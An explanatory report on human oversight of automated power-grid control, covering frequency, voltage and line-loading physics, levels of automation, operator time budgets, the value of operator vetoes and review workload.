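# Human oversight of automated decisions in power grids: where it helps and where it fails

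## How a power grid is controlled and what its operators do

A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, transformers and local wires that produces electricity and delivers it to customers. Its high-voltage transmission network moves power between regions, and its lower-voltage distribution network brings power to homes and factories. Grid companies run these networks. Some own their lines, while others, such as North America's independent system operators, own none and direct the use of other companies' equipment. A grid company's operators are the people on shift in its control room.

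Automatic devices do most of the controlling. Operators supervise them, approve some of their actions, correct the results of others and occasionally override one. Some grid companies have begun to use AI tools that recommend actions, and researchers are building software agents that would take such actions themselves. It is hard to judge how much protection operators add, because oversight can fail for three unrelated reasons. The operator may have too little time to act, the screen may show the grid incorrectly, or the operator may not be checking the screen.

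### Frequency, voltage and line loading

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), an introduction by the staff of the US federal energy regulator, explains that customers consume electricity the instant plants produce it. Supply and demand must match at every moment, even on a grid with batteries or pumped-water storage, because storage counts as demand while it charges and as supply while it discharges.

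A mismatch between generation and demand changes the grid's frequency. Grids carry alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. It completes 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America and 50 Hz in Europe and most of the world. Conventional generators across an interconnected grid turn in step, so NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) likens the grid to a single large machine whose speed is the frequency. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the continent's reliability standards.) When a plant fails, customers keep drawing the same power. The missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. Engineers call this stored rotational energy inertia. Wind farms, solar plants and batteries connect through power electronics and do not inherently supply inertia,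 though their controls can respond to a falling frequency very quickly.

Grid frequency must stay within a narrow range, and a plant failure can push it out of that range within seconds. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 30,000 megawatts (MW) of demand and thirty identical plants of 1,000 MW. When one plant fails, each of the other 29 supplies about 34 MW from the energy of its spinning generator, which slows down. Frequency falls from 60 Hz by roughly a quarter of a hertz per second. If nothing else responds, after about two seconds it reaches 59.5 Hz, the level at which relays in most of the United States start to disconnect customers.

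Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires, and unlike frequency, it differs from place to place. Holding it steady requires reactive power, the part of the flow that builds up and releases the electric and magnetic fields in lines, motors and transformers without doing useful work. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a region can have voltage problems even when frequency is normal. Voltage that is too low can keep falling until it collapses, while voltage that is too high damages insulation, so relays disconnect equipment to prevent that damage.

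Line loading is the amount of power a line carries relative to what it can safely carry. Current heats the metal, which expands, and the line sags towards the vegetation below. Because heating takes time, grid companies commonly give a line one limit for continuous use and higher limits for short emergencies. Operators cannot simply choose which line the power takes, because it divides among all available paths according to their electrical resistance to alternating current. If a line disconnects, its load moves at once to neighbouring lines, which can overload one of them and cause it to disconnect too. A sequence in which each disconnection overloads or disturbs the rest of the grid and causes the next is called a cascade. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the two governments' report on the 2003 blackout, lists balance, scheduled voltages and the heating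 limits of lines among the seven concepts behind North American reliability standards.

### The control layers, from fastest to slowest

Several layers of control share this work, and they overlap in time. The ranges below for governors, automatic generation control and redispatch follow NERC; the others are typical values.

| Layer | Time scale | What or who acts | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
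| Protection relays | Fractions of a second | A local device | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
| Automatic load shedding | Fractions of a second to seconds after a threshold | Relays on customer circuits | Engineers choose thresholds and circuits in advance |
| Remedial action schemes | Fractions of a second to seconds | Pre-programmed logic | Engineers choose trigger and response; operators may switch the scheme on or off |
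| Generator governors | First seconds, with the main effect at 10–60 seconds | A speed controller at each plant | Engineers choose the settings in advance |
| Automatic generation control | 1–10 minutes | Central software | Operators watch and can take over |
| Operator switching and redispatch | Minutes to hours | Operators | In the control room, at the time |
| Day-ahead planning | The day before | Planners and market software | In the planning office |

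A protection relay measures current and voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a dangerous condition, usually a short circuit caused by lightning, a tree or broken equipment. On the highest-voltage lines, this commonly takes less than a tenth of a second. The relay has no information about the rest of the grid, and some relays can confuse heavy flow at low voltage with a distant short circuit. A relay that trips for this reason disconnects a healthy line just when the grid needs it most. FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010) therefore requires companies to set such relays to detect every fault without limiting the load a line may carry. It also prohibits settings that would interfere with operators' ability to take remedial action.

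Automatic load shedding disconnects customers, without human approval, when frequency or voltage falls too far. It disconnects the first block of customers at 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and at 59.3 Hz in Texas, then further blocks if the frequency keeps falling. Denholm and colleagues note that the first threshold is less than one per cent below normal. Load shedding cuts power to some customers so that the rest keep theirs, and it works only if the blocks are large enough and are disconnected quickly enough.

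A remedial action scheme, also called a special protection scheme, responds to a specified event that engineers have studied beforehand. For example, if two lines carry the output of a group of hydroelectric plants to a city and one line trips, the scheme immediately disconnects some of the generators so that the other line does not overload. Grid companies like these schemes because they permit heavier use of existing lines, but the schemes depend on logic written for the cases their designers thought of. Marot, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition*, report that such schemes have proliferated, along with automatic reclosing, which puts a line back into service after a passing fault. Several of these writers work for the French and Dutch grid companies, RTE and TenneT.

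Governors regulate individual plants. A governor detects changes in frequency and opens or closes the valve that feeds steam, gas or water to the turbine, much like cruise control in a car. It can raise output only if the plant is running below full capacity. Governors stop a fall in frequency and stabilise it, but they do not bring it back to 60 Hz.

That job belongs to automatic generation control, which is software in the control room. It collects measurements every few seconds and computes a number called the area control error (ACE), the amount by which a grid company's own territory is out of balance. Leaving aside a correction for meter errors, the formula is

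ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

where NI_A and NI_S are the actual and scheduled net flows of power out of the territory, F_A and F_S the actual and scheduled frequency, and B a negative number that states how many megawatts the company owes the common grid for each tenth of a hertz. NERC gives the case of a company that has bought 300 MW from its neighbours while 310 MW is flowing in, at 60.01 Hz and with B at −50. Its ACE is (−310 + 300) − 10(−50)(0.01), or −10 + 5, which makes −5 MW. The software then signals plants to produce 5 MW more, even though the frequency is a little high, because this company is taking more than its share. Every company on the grid does the same sum, and together they hold the frequency without a central commander.

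Above this layer, operators act themselves. They can switch lines and substation connections to reroute power, raise the output of some plants and lower that of others (redispatch), draw on batteries, or ask for small cuts in consumption. As a last resort, they can order customers' supply cut, which is called manual load shedding to distinguish it from the automatic kind. These measures differ greatly in speed. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that switching is quick while starting a plant can take hours. According to FERC, a gas turbine takes minutes to start and a steam plant takes several hours. An operator who expects a shortage at six in the evening may therefore have to decide by early afternoon whether to start a plant, and will sometimes start one that turns out not to be needed.

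Much of that judgement happens the day before. Planners forecast demand, wind and sun, market software selects the plants that will run, and engineers check which lines can be out for maintenance. A bad plan leaves the operators with few options during their shift. NERC (2009) includes advance planning in its definition of a balancing authority, a grid company responsible for combining plans for its resources ahead of time and then balancing supply and demand in its area in real time.

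### Inside the control room

Operators see the grid only through the energy management system, the software that collects measurements, raises alarms, estimates the state of the grid and sends commands. It typically polls each measuring point every two to six seconds.

Some meter readings arrive late, some are missing and a few are wrong, so a program called a state estimator looks for the set of voltages across the grid that best fits all the readings together. It usually picks the set of voltages x that minimises the sum of (z_i − h_i(x))²/σ_i², where z_i is a reading, h_i(x) is the value the meter would show if x were true, and σ_i is the meter's expected error. A reading that fits badly with those around it indicates a faulty meter. The calculation also depends on a correct model of which lines are in service. If the model includes a line that has tripped, the estimator may return a wrong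 answer or none.

Operators use that estimate to check whether the grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires it to survive the loss of any single element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. For example, two identical lines might connect a region of power plants to a city, each carrying 600 MW with a limit of 1,000 MW. If one trips, the other must carry 1,200 MW, so the grid already violates the rule and the operator must reduce the flow even though both lines are within their limits. To find such cases, contingency analysis starts from the estimated state, removes one element, recalculates flows and voltages, and records any violation. It then repeats this for the next element, working through hundreds or thousands of cases every few minutes.

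After the grid loses an element, the rule applies again to the weakened grid, and a different element becomes the one whose loss is most dangerous. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American policy gave operators thirty minutes to return the grid to a condition that could survive the next loss. Their method of work depends on this interval, because the grid should withstand the first loss unaided but people have to prepare it for another. The rule no longer protects the grid if a second element fails before they finish, or if they do not know about the first loss.

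Alarms are supposed to alert operators to problems, but Marot and colleagues report that upgrades to protection and control equipment have typically brought a vast increase in the number of alarms and data points reaching the control room. Operators have to pick out what matters. They also have to connect information from separate screens and programs, which Marot and colleagues consider workable for up to about ten applications and impractical beyond that.

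Operators still find remedies largely by hand. An operator who suspects a problem uses experience to choose possible actions, tests them in a simulation, and carries out one that works. Day-ahead studies suggest candidate actions, and forecasts in five-minute steps cover the next few hours. Marot, Rozier and colleagues describe this routine to argue for an AI assistant they are designing for RTE, so they have a reason to emphasize its burdens. Still, their description fits the tools, since most warn of a problem and few propose a solution.

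Operators can open many breakers from their desks, but they have to telephone the staff who run power plants and the neighbouring grid companies that control their own lines. The person receiving an instruction normally repeats it back before acting, and the operator confirms or corrects it. This takes a few seconds and prevents serious misunderstandings. Calls also give operators evidence that did not come through their own computers, such as when plant staff report odd voltages or a neighbouring company asks about a line. In North America, the companies that do the balancing are overseen by reliability coordinators, whose operators monitor a wider area. This means more people are watching the grid, but it also adds another call.

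### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

This report distinguishes three arrangements between people and automation. With a human in the loop, the automation's action waits for a person's approval. For example, when PJM, the grid company that covers all or part of thirteen US states, dispatches power plants, software calculates new output targets and an operator approves them before they go out. With a human on the loop, the automation acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The standard example is automatic generation control, which adjusts plants all day but which an operator can suspend to dispatch by hand. Under full automation, no person can affect the action while it is under way. Relays that clear short circuits and automatic load shedding both work this way.

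Engineers and psychologists have used a finer scale since 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. In the version that later became standard, its ten levels run as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
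3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

PJM's dispatch is at level 5. Automatic generation control and protection relays are both at about level 7, because they act first and the control room learns of it afterwards. But an operator has minutes to correct generation control that is behaving badly, and no time to stop a relay. The scale misses most of this difference because its levels are defined mainly by who acts and who finds out, and only level 6 includes a time limit.

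It also treats a system as if it had one level of automation throughout. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* by dividing automation into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying that out. In a control room, meters and communication links have automated almost all of the gathering, and state estimation and contingency analysis have automated most of the analysis. Operators still choose most remedies, which they carry out partly by remote command and partly by telephone. An operator may thus have full authority over a decision but depend entirely on software for the facts behind it, so the operator's approval does not protect against errors in gathering or analysis.

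In their 2022 paper on control centres, Marot and colleagues expect that keeping a person in the loop should improve that person's awareness of the grid. They would allow designers to leave out the operator's confirmation where a fast response is necessary and where an automated process keeps producing the expected result. The need for speed is a strong reason, but a record of good results is a weaker one, because a long run of them also leads people to stop checking.

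### Complacency, bias and Bainbridge's argument

Psychologists distinguish two problems in how people use automation. Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system that usually works. An operator who stops comparing the results of contingency analysis with the line readings, because they have agreed for years, is complacent in this sense even if no harm follows. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice, or the absence of an alarm, over other available evidence. An operator shows this bias if a neighbouring company calls to report a tripped line and the operator concludes that the caller must be mistaken because the alarm screen shows nothing. Laboratory experiments have measured both complacency and bias. Neither term applies to an operator whose only screen was wrong or who had only two seconds to respond.

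The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which leaves operators with the hard and unusual cases, as well as the job of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

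Automation also makes it harder for operators to do this well. Manual skills decline without use, and people can easily recall how a process behaves only if they use that knowledge often. Someone who has been controlling a process for the past hour knows its current state, whereas someone who takes over at the moment of failure has to work it out under pressure while the system is already malfunctioning. Monitoring the process beforehand does not solve this, because people cannot pay effective attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens. A designer can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails.

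The argument applies well to power grids. Marot and colleagues foresee operators planning hours ahead while automation controls the grid in real time, much as airline pilots set a course for the autopilot. Operators would step in only when the automation is unavailable or does not work as expected. The only real-time task they expect operators to keep is handling unplanned outages that automatic reclosing does not clear, which they call very rare. Operators would therefore have hardly any recent practice when they had to deal with the grid's most serious problems.

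Today's operators still switch equipment by hand and study outages, which maintains some of their knowledge, but planned switching in calm conditions is poor preparation for a cascading failure. Operators can practice for emergencies in simulators, which Bainbridge recommended along with regular periods of manual control. She also noted that instructors can only simulate failures that somebody has imagined. Her argument implies that a very reliable system may need the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice on the job.

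She also argues that companies often give a decision to a computer because a person could not make it quickly enough or weigh all the variables. That person therefore cannot check the computer's decision as it happens. At most, they can judge whether the result looks acceptable, and only if the process leaves time for that.

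## Calculating when a person can usefully intervene

Bainbridge's argument leaves open how often a process gives a person enough time to correct what the computer has done. For many disturbances on a power grid, a short calculation gives a fair estimate. An operator can change the outcome only if

T_available > T_alarm + T_diagnosis + T_decision + T_coordination + T_execution

T_available is the time from the start of the disturbance until a relay acts or equipment is damaged. It is compared with the time an intervention takes, which has five parts. T_alarm is the time until a warning reaches the operator's screen, T_diagnosis is the time the operator needs to work out what has happened, and T_decision is the time needed to choose a remedy. T_coordination is the time spent on telephone calls to power plants and neighbouring grid companies, and T_execution is the time the equipment takes to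 respond.

If the alarm appears after 10 seconds, diagnosis takes two minutes, the decision one minute, the calls two minutes, and the plant needs three minutes to change its output, the whole response takes a little over eight minutes. These values are illustrative, and a confusing event could easily double or triple the diagnosis time. Because the steps mostly follow one another, speeding up one has a limited effect. An AI tool that cuts the decision from a minute to a second still leaves a total of more than seven minutes.

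Lack of time, lack of information and lack of attention affect different parts of this inequality. Physics determines only T_available. When an event is too fast, T_available is so small that nothing the operator does will help. A wrong display lengthens T_diagnosis, possibly without limit, because nobody can diagnose the loss of a line that the screen still shows in service. An operator who has stopped checking takes longer to notice an alarm.

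### Frequency: a few seconds

When a grid loses generation, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

df/dt = −(f₀ × ΔP) / (2 × E_k)

where f is the frequency in hertz and t the time in seconds, f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power in megawatts, and E_k is the kinetic energy stored in all the rotating generators, in megawatt-seconds. The formula follows from the conservation of energy, since the energy of the spinning machines is proportional to the square of their speed.

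For example, if a 50 Hz grid with 200,000 MW-seconds of stored energy loses 2,000 MW of generation, the frequency falls at (50 × 2,000) / (2 × 200,000), or 0.25 Hz per second. Without any other response, it reaches 49 Hz after about four seconds. The stored energy could in principle replace the lost generation for 100 seconds, but the grid can use only about 4% of it before the frequency falls to 49 Hz.

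The example is close to a real grid. According to Nordic Analysis Group's *Requirements for Minimum Inertia in the Nordic Power System* (2025), the grid shared by Finland, Sweden, Norway and eastern Denmark stored an average of 194,000 MW-seconds of energy in 2024, with a minimum of 131,000. The largest single loss that the Nordic grid companies plan for is 1,450 MW, from the nuclear unit Oskarshamn 3, and a large trip can remove about 15,000 MW-seconds of the stored energy as well. By the formula, frequency would fall to 49.0 Hz in about five seconds in an average hour and about three seconds in the worst hour of the year. The companies treat 49.0 Hz as the floor because massive load shedding follows below it.

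In reality the frequency would fall more slowly, because automatic reserves start to respond and some motors draw less power as they slow down. The operator would still not have time to intervene. According to the Nordic Analysis Group, reserves that activate within one second affect the frequency after roughly two seconds. If they don't stop the fall, load-shedding relays act next. The energy management system collects readings only every two to six seconds, so T_alarm alone can take up all the available time.

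A grid that breaks into pieces is in a worse position, because one piece may lose a large share of its supply at once. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, found that in serious events on the continental grid, an imbalance of 20% corresponded to a frequency change of 0.5 to 1 Hz per second. At the faster rate, frequency would fall from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in one second. ENTSO-E did not consider lower inertia critical for ordinary plant failures with a loss of 3,000 MW, as long as the continental grid stays in one piece.

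### An overloaded line: several minutes

A transmission line gives operators more time because the metal has to heat up before it sags too far. The standard approximation treats the line as a single body that gains heat from the current and loses it to the air. Let r be the conductor's temperature rise above the surrounding air, divided by the rise that the line's rating permits, and let i be the current divided by the rated current. Heating is proportional to the square of the current, so

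τ × dr/dt = i² − r

where τ, the time constant, is the time the line takes to cover 63% of the distance to its new temperature. If the current jumps from i₀, at which the line had settled, to i₁, the line reaches its limit (r = 1) after

t = τ × ln[(i₁² − i₀²) / (i₁² − 1)]

For example, a line may be carrying 80% of its rated current when a neighbouring line trips and pushes it to 120%. With an illustrative thermal time constant of 15 minutes, the line would reach its temperature limit in t = 15 × ln(0.80/0.44), or about nine minutes. The eight-minute response above would leave about one minute to spare.

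*Implementing a Line Thermal Protection Element Using Programmable Logic* (Benmouyal, Bryson and Palmer, 2003) gives a time constant of 12.15 minutes for Drake, a common type of conductor, in a light wind of two feet per second. With that value, the nine minutes shrink to a little over seven, and the same operator would be too late. The full model in the paper, whose authors work for the relay maker Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, also includes the sun's heat and the rise in the metal's resistance as it warms, which the simple version here leaves out. If the wind drops after the trip, the line cools less and the operator has less time than calculated.

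The loading before and after the trip matters even more than the type of conductor. With the 15-minute constant, the formula gives these illustrative times:

| Current before the trip | Current after the trip | Time to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of rating | 105% of rating | 23 minutes |
| 50% | 120% | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 120% | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 150% | 4 minutes |
| 95% | 120% | 3 minutes |
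| 80% | 200% | Under 2 minutes |

An operator who lowers a line's loading from 95% to 80% during a quiet afternoon triples the time available to intervene that evening if a trip causes the same overload. Much of operators' preventive work gives them more time to intervene, even if they don't think of it that way.

The choice of alarm also affects how long an operator has to act. In their worked example, Benmouyal and colleagues set an alarm at 80 °C and a trip at 90 °C, based on the temperature the relay calculates. Suppose the air is at 40 °C and the load on the line with the 15-minute time constant rises from 80% to 120% of its rating. The line starts at 72 °C, passes 80 °C after about three minutes and reaches 90 °C after nine. An operator who relied on the temperature alarm would have less than six minutes before the trip, whereas an alarm on the current would have appeared almost immediately.

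Decision support tools can also use up these minutes. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which an operator at the Dutch grid company TenneT uses an AI tool to handle a sudden outage. The operator restricts the search to one region and asks for a result within five minutes. If the search took that long, more than half of the nine minutes would be gone before the operator saw any options.

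Grid companies use this physics to set deadlines. In a May 2026 revision of its transmission manual, PJM (2026) gives each line and transformer a normal rating and three emergency ratings, the highest of which is the load dump rating. Operators must bring the actual flow below that rating within five minutes, and below the next-highest, the short-term emergency rating, within 15 minutes. Equipment should be able to carry its load dump rating for at least 15 minutes without tripping, so the five-minute rule leaves time for slow diagnosis or a failed remedy. On its more important equipment, PJM also requires a gap of at least 3% between the short-term emergency and load dump ratings, so that operators notice when a serious overload is becoming critical.

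Manual load shedding, the last resort, takes effect much faster than a power plant can change its output, which reduces T_execution. An operator authorized to shed load can still succeed when redispatch alone would come too late.

### Overvoltage: little time after the first trip

Voltage responds almost at once to a change in reactive power, whereas a line heats slowly. Suppose a power plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects because its relay measures too high a voltage. The reactive power it no longer absorbs raises the voltage at neighbouring plants, and their relays disconnect them too. If each step took one second, to use an illustrative value, ten plants would disconnect in ten seconds. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 included a cascade of this kind.

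When a line overloads because a neighbouring line has tripped, the trip serves as a warning, and operators still have minutes to act. In an overvoltage cascade, nearly all of the useful time comes before the first plant disconnects, while the voltage is high or unsteady but still tolerable. Operators can use that time to switch in equipment that absorbs reactive power, for example, but they have to recognise that a cascade is close, and there is no simple formula for calculating how long they have.

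### Why North American rules allow at most thirty minutes

The most critical limits on the North American grid are called interconnection reliability operating limits. Exceeding one could make the grid unstable, break it apart or cause cascading outages. Each limit has a maximum time, T_v, that a grid company may exceed it.

In 2003 the thirty-minute deadline applied to all operating security limits, an earlier and broader category. NERC's *Questions & Answers About the Operate within IROLs Standard* (2003) explains that the deadline was meant to give operators enough time to recognise a problem and correct it. It was therefore based on an estimate of how long people need, which may differ from how long the grid can safely wait.

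The draft standard that NERC was explaining would have based each T_v on risk instead. Some limits could not safely be exceeded for more than ten minutes, and for some the permitted time might be zero. Others might have been allowed more than thirty minutes, partly because a uniform deadline could rule out slower remedies through the electricity market. The final definition, recorded in FERC's *Order Granting Clarification* (2008), kept separate times but capped them at thirty minutes. It defines T_v as the longest time a limit can be violated before the risk becomes unacceptable. FERC added that a violation is acceptable only in the limited time after a grid element has failed, while operators are working to end the violation.

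Thirty minutes is the longest the grid may stay in a dangerous state, but operators might have less time than that to act. Where T_v is zero, they have no time to correct a violation and must prevent it.

NERC's *Transmission Operations*, the standard that applies this rule to grid companies, also requires them to assess the state of the grid at least every thirty minutes. If a violation began just after one assessment and was not found until the next, T_alarm would have taken up all the time allowed. In practice contingency analysis usually runs every few minutes and operators watch the readings in between, so this should happen only when those tools fail. A company must tell its reliability coordinator and affected neighbours about an unplanned failure of its monitoring tools if the failure lasts thirty minutes or more. By then a critical limit may have been exceeded for the full permitted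 time without anyone outside the company knowing that its operators could not see the violation.

### What a veto is worth

An operator with plenty of time can still make matters worse by blocking a correct action. This calculation uses illustrative numbers and assumes a human in the loop who reviews, and can veto, every action a machine recommends.

The machine makes 100,000 recommendations, of which 100 (0.1%) are wrong. The operator catches 70 of these errors (70%) and lets 30 through. The operator also wrongly vetoes 1,998 (2%) of the 99,900 correct recommendations, and so blocks about 28.5 correct actions for every error stopped.

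To decide whether this is worthwhile, let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of errors the operator catches, and v the share of correct actions the operator vetoes. Let C_E be the cost of an error that goes through and C_V the cost of blocking a correct action. The check pays for itself if

e × h × C_E > (1 − e) × v × C_V

or, after rearranging,

C_E / C_V > (1 − e) × v / (e × h)

The right-hand side is 1,998/70, so the check is worth having only if a wrong action costs more than about 28.5 times as much as a false veto, which blocks a correct action. This leaves out the cost of the operator's time. If each review costs a hundredth as much as a false veto, 100,000 reviews add the equivalent of 1,000 false vetoes, and the required ratio rises to about 43.

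Changing one value at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change from the example | Errors caught | Correct actions blocked | Required cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 1,998 | 28.5 |
| Machine error rate of 1% | 700 | 1,980 | 2.8 |
| Machine error rate of 0.01% | 7 | 2,000 | 286 |
| Catch rate of 35% | 35 | 1,998 | 57 |
| False-veto rate of 0.5% | 70 | 500 | 7 |

If the tool makes a tenth as many errors and the operator is as good as before, the required cost ratio becomes ten times as high. A check that was clearly worthwhile when a company introduced the tool may therefore stop being worthwhile as the tool improves. But accuracy alone doesn't determine whether to keep the check, because the few remaining errors may be the ones that cause blackouts.

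The last row of the table is harder to achieve than it looks, and signal detection theory explains why. Operators rarely have proof that a recommendation is wrong, so they veto it when their suspicion passes some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false vetoes but lets more real errors through. In the usual version of the theory, suspicion levels for correct and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, called d′, measures how well the operator can tell them apart. A catch rate of 70% with 2% false vetoes corresponds to a d′ of about 2.6.

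If the same operator becomes more reluctant to object and wrongly vetoes only 0.5% of correct actions, the catch rate falls to 50%. The check now stops 50 errors and blocks about 500 correct actions, so it is worthwhile only if an error does more than 10 times as much harm as a blocked correct action. If the operator becomes more suspicious and wrongly vetoes 10% of correct actions, the catch rate rises to 90%, but the check blocks nearly 10,000 correct actions, and an error would have to do more than about 111 times as much harm. The operator would need better information or training to catch 70 errors with only 500 false vetoes.

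The break-even ratio can also be misleading because it averages over all of the operator's vetoes, from those that block obvious errors to those that block recommendations that looked barely suspicious enough. With a d′ of 2.6 and a false-veto rate of 2%, the borderline vetoes block about 139 correct actions for every error they stop. If an error does 50 times as much harm as a false veto, the check as a whole is worthwhile, but the operator should veto less often.

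The harm from each kind of error depends on the situation. During day-ahead planning, rejecting a good plan may mean using a slightly more expensive one, while accepting a bad plan could put a region at risk, which could plausibly be thousands of times as harmful. When a line is already overheating, rejecting a good remedy leaves the overload in place, which may be about as harmful as choosing a bad remedy. The same operator, with the same skill, could then do more harm than good by objecting. Whether a veto comes with an alternative matters a great deal in that situation.

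### Errors that the operator and the machine share

The calculation assumes that the operator catches 70% of the machine's errors. Testing how often operators are right in general could easily give the wrong figure, because their mistakes may not be independent of the machine's. If they were independent, the chance that both fail would be the product of their separate error rates, and 0.1% × 30% gives 30 undetected errors in 100,000 decisions.

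The least believable assumption here is that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's, because both often rely on the same state estimate. If that estimate shows a tripped line as still in service, the machine may recommend an action that would overload another line. The operator tests the action in a simulation that starts from the same estimate, finds no problem and approves it.

If half of the machine's errors come from shared data and the operator catches none of those, the operator stops 35 errors instead of 70 and lets 65 through. The operator still blocks 1,998 correct actions, so the required cost ratio doubles to 57. If shared data causes 80% of the errors, the operator catches only 14 and the ratio rises to 143. A company that tested its operators with faulty recommendations on correct data would measure a catch rate of 70% and miss the problem.

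Complacency also makes the operator's errors depend on the machine's past performance, an effect that laboratory experiments have measured. Difficult conditions affect the software and the operator at once. A storm can produce combinations of outages that the software handles badly while keeping the operator busy with calls and alarms. The catch rate is then lowest when errors are most frequent, and an average over a quiet year would not show this.

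Evidence from another source, such as a separate meter, a neighbouring company's model or a telephone call from a substation, helps fix shared errors. A second reviewer looking at the same screen does little to fix them. A less experienced person with separate evidence may catch errors that an expert with only the machine's own data cannot.

The formula also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and equally easy to spot. Human checks prevent less harm than a 70% catch rate suggests if operators mainly catch crude mistakes that would have done little damage, and far more if they are particularly good at recognising an action that could black out a city.

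### When the reviews do not fit into the hour

A review also takes time. If a tool makes 40 recommendations an hour and a proper review of each takes two minutes, the operator needs 80 minutes of review for every hour on shift. These numbers are illustrative too, but at these rates even a skilled and diligent operator can finish only 30 reviews an hour, so the queue grows by ten every hour. After three hours, a new recommendation waits an hour for review.

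Even a workload that fits on paper causes delays, because recommendations do not arrive at regular intervals. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and reviews of random length, the average wait is

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. At 15 recommendations an hour, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is two minutes. At 24 an hour, ρ is 0.8 and the wait is eight minutes. The operator still appears to have 12 free minutes in the hour, but the wait belongs on the right-hand side of the time budget, and eight minutes would use up almost all of the nine available for the overloaded line.

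The estimate is also generous, because operators have other work. NERC's 2003 explanation of its draft standard describes monitoring as an active task. An operator who has been watching the grid should be able to say without preparation whether it has exceeded any critical limit and for how long. An operator working through a queue of approvals may be unable to do this.

An operator with too many reviews will probably shorten them. At one minute each, 40 reviews take 40 minutes, and the statistics no longer show a queue. If the catch rate fell from 70% to 40% as a result, the required cost ratio would rise from 28.5 to 50. The company's records would show that a person had approved every action, but not that the catch rate had fallen.

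Reviewing fewer recommendations usually makes more sense. Suppose the software can pick out the riskiest quarter, which contains 80% of the errors. The operator then reviews ten recommendations an hour, which takes 20 minutes. Out of 100,000 recommendations, 25,000 get a review, and at the original rates the operator catches 56 errors and blocks 498 correct actions. Reviewing everything would catch 70 errors, but reviewing only the riskiest quarter lowers the required cost ratio from 28.5 to about 9 and leaves the operator with a manageable workload. The selection is the weak point, because software that judges risk from the same faulty data that caused the errors will send the dangerous cases through without review.

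### Approving a rule in advance

People can also make the decision earlier. Instead of approving each action, they approve a rule: if a stated condition occurs, the automation may take a stated action, within a stated limit. Diagnosis, decision and coordination then take place days or months before the event. During the event itself, the condition becomes

T_available > T_detection + T_execution

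where T_detection is the time the automation needs to recognise the condition.

For the overloaded line, a rule might allow software to reduce the output of one named power plant by up to 300 MW if one named line trips and the neighbouring line exceeds 110% of its rating. If detection took five seconds and the plant took three minutes to respond (both illustrative figures), the automation would finish with almost six of the nine minutes left. An operator on the loop could use that time to check whether the reduction had worked. The 300 MW cap matters as much as the trigger because it limits the damage if the software acts on a false reading.

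People can only make decisions about frequency in advance. The Nordic grid companies forecast the grid's stored energy a week ahead and use the forecast to decide how much fast reserve they need. The reserve then acts automatically. If 100,000 MW-seconds of stored energy remained after the largest loss, which the companies regard as a very low level, about 300 MW of fast reserve would keep the frequency above 49.0 Hz. They buy more than that because the model and the forecast may be wrong. If Finland's Olkiluoto 3 nuclear unit trips, a separate scheme automatically disconnects 300 MW of load, so the grid has to make up for 1,300 MW instead of 1,600 MW.

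A day ahead, operators have time to think but may not know where congestion will occur. Closer to real time, forecasts become more certain, but operators are under more time pressure. Koster and colleagues observed this trade-off in two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked.

The design that Koster and colleagues propose spreads the operator's decisions over time instead of choosing a single moment for them. The day before, operators and software explore several weather forecasts and prepare a family of plans without committing to any. Later they adopt a set of staggered measures, which the software keeps testing against new forecasts, alerting the operator if conditions move outside the range for which the plans work. This is still only a design, and Koster and colleagues have not shown that operators make better decisions with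 it. But it lets operators do the careful thinking while they have time, so that at the end they have the smaller task of judging whether the plan still fits.

Existing procedures work partly like this. PJM allows switching that its staff have arranged and approved beforehand, and it simulates such options in its day-ahead studies. When a North American grid company finds that it has exceeded a limit, NERC's standard requires it to start its operating plan. AESO's *Transmission Operations*, the version of that standard that takes effect in Alberta, Canada, in 2028, describes such plans as a mixture of general procedures and specific instructions. Temporary guides supplement them for problems that the daily studies reveal. A prepared plan removes most of T_decision, although the operator still needs to diagnose which plan applies.

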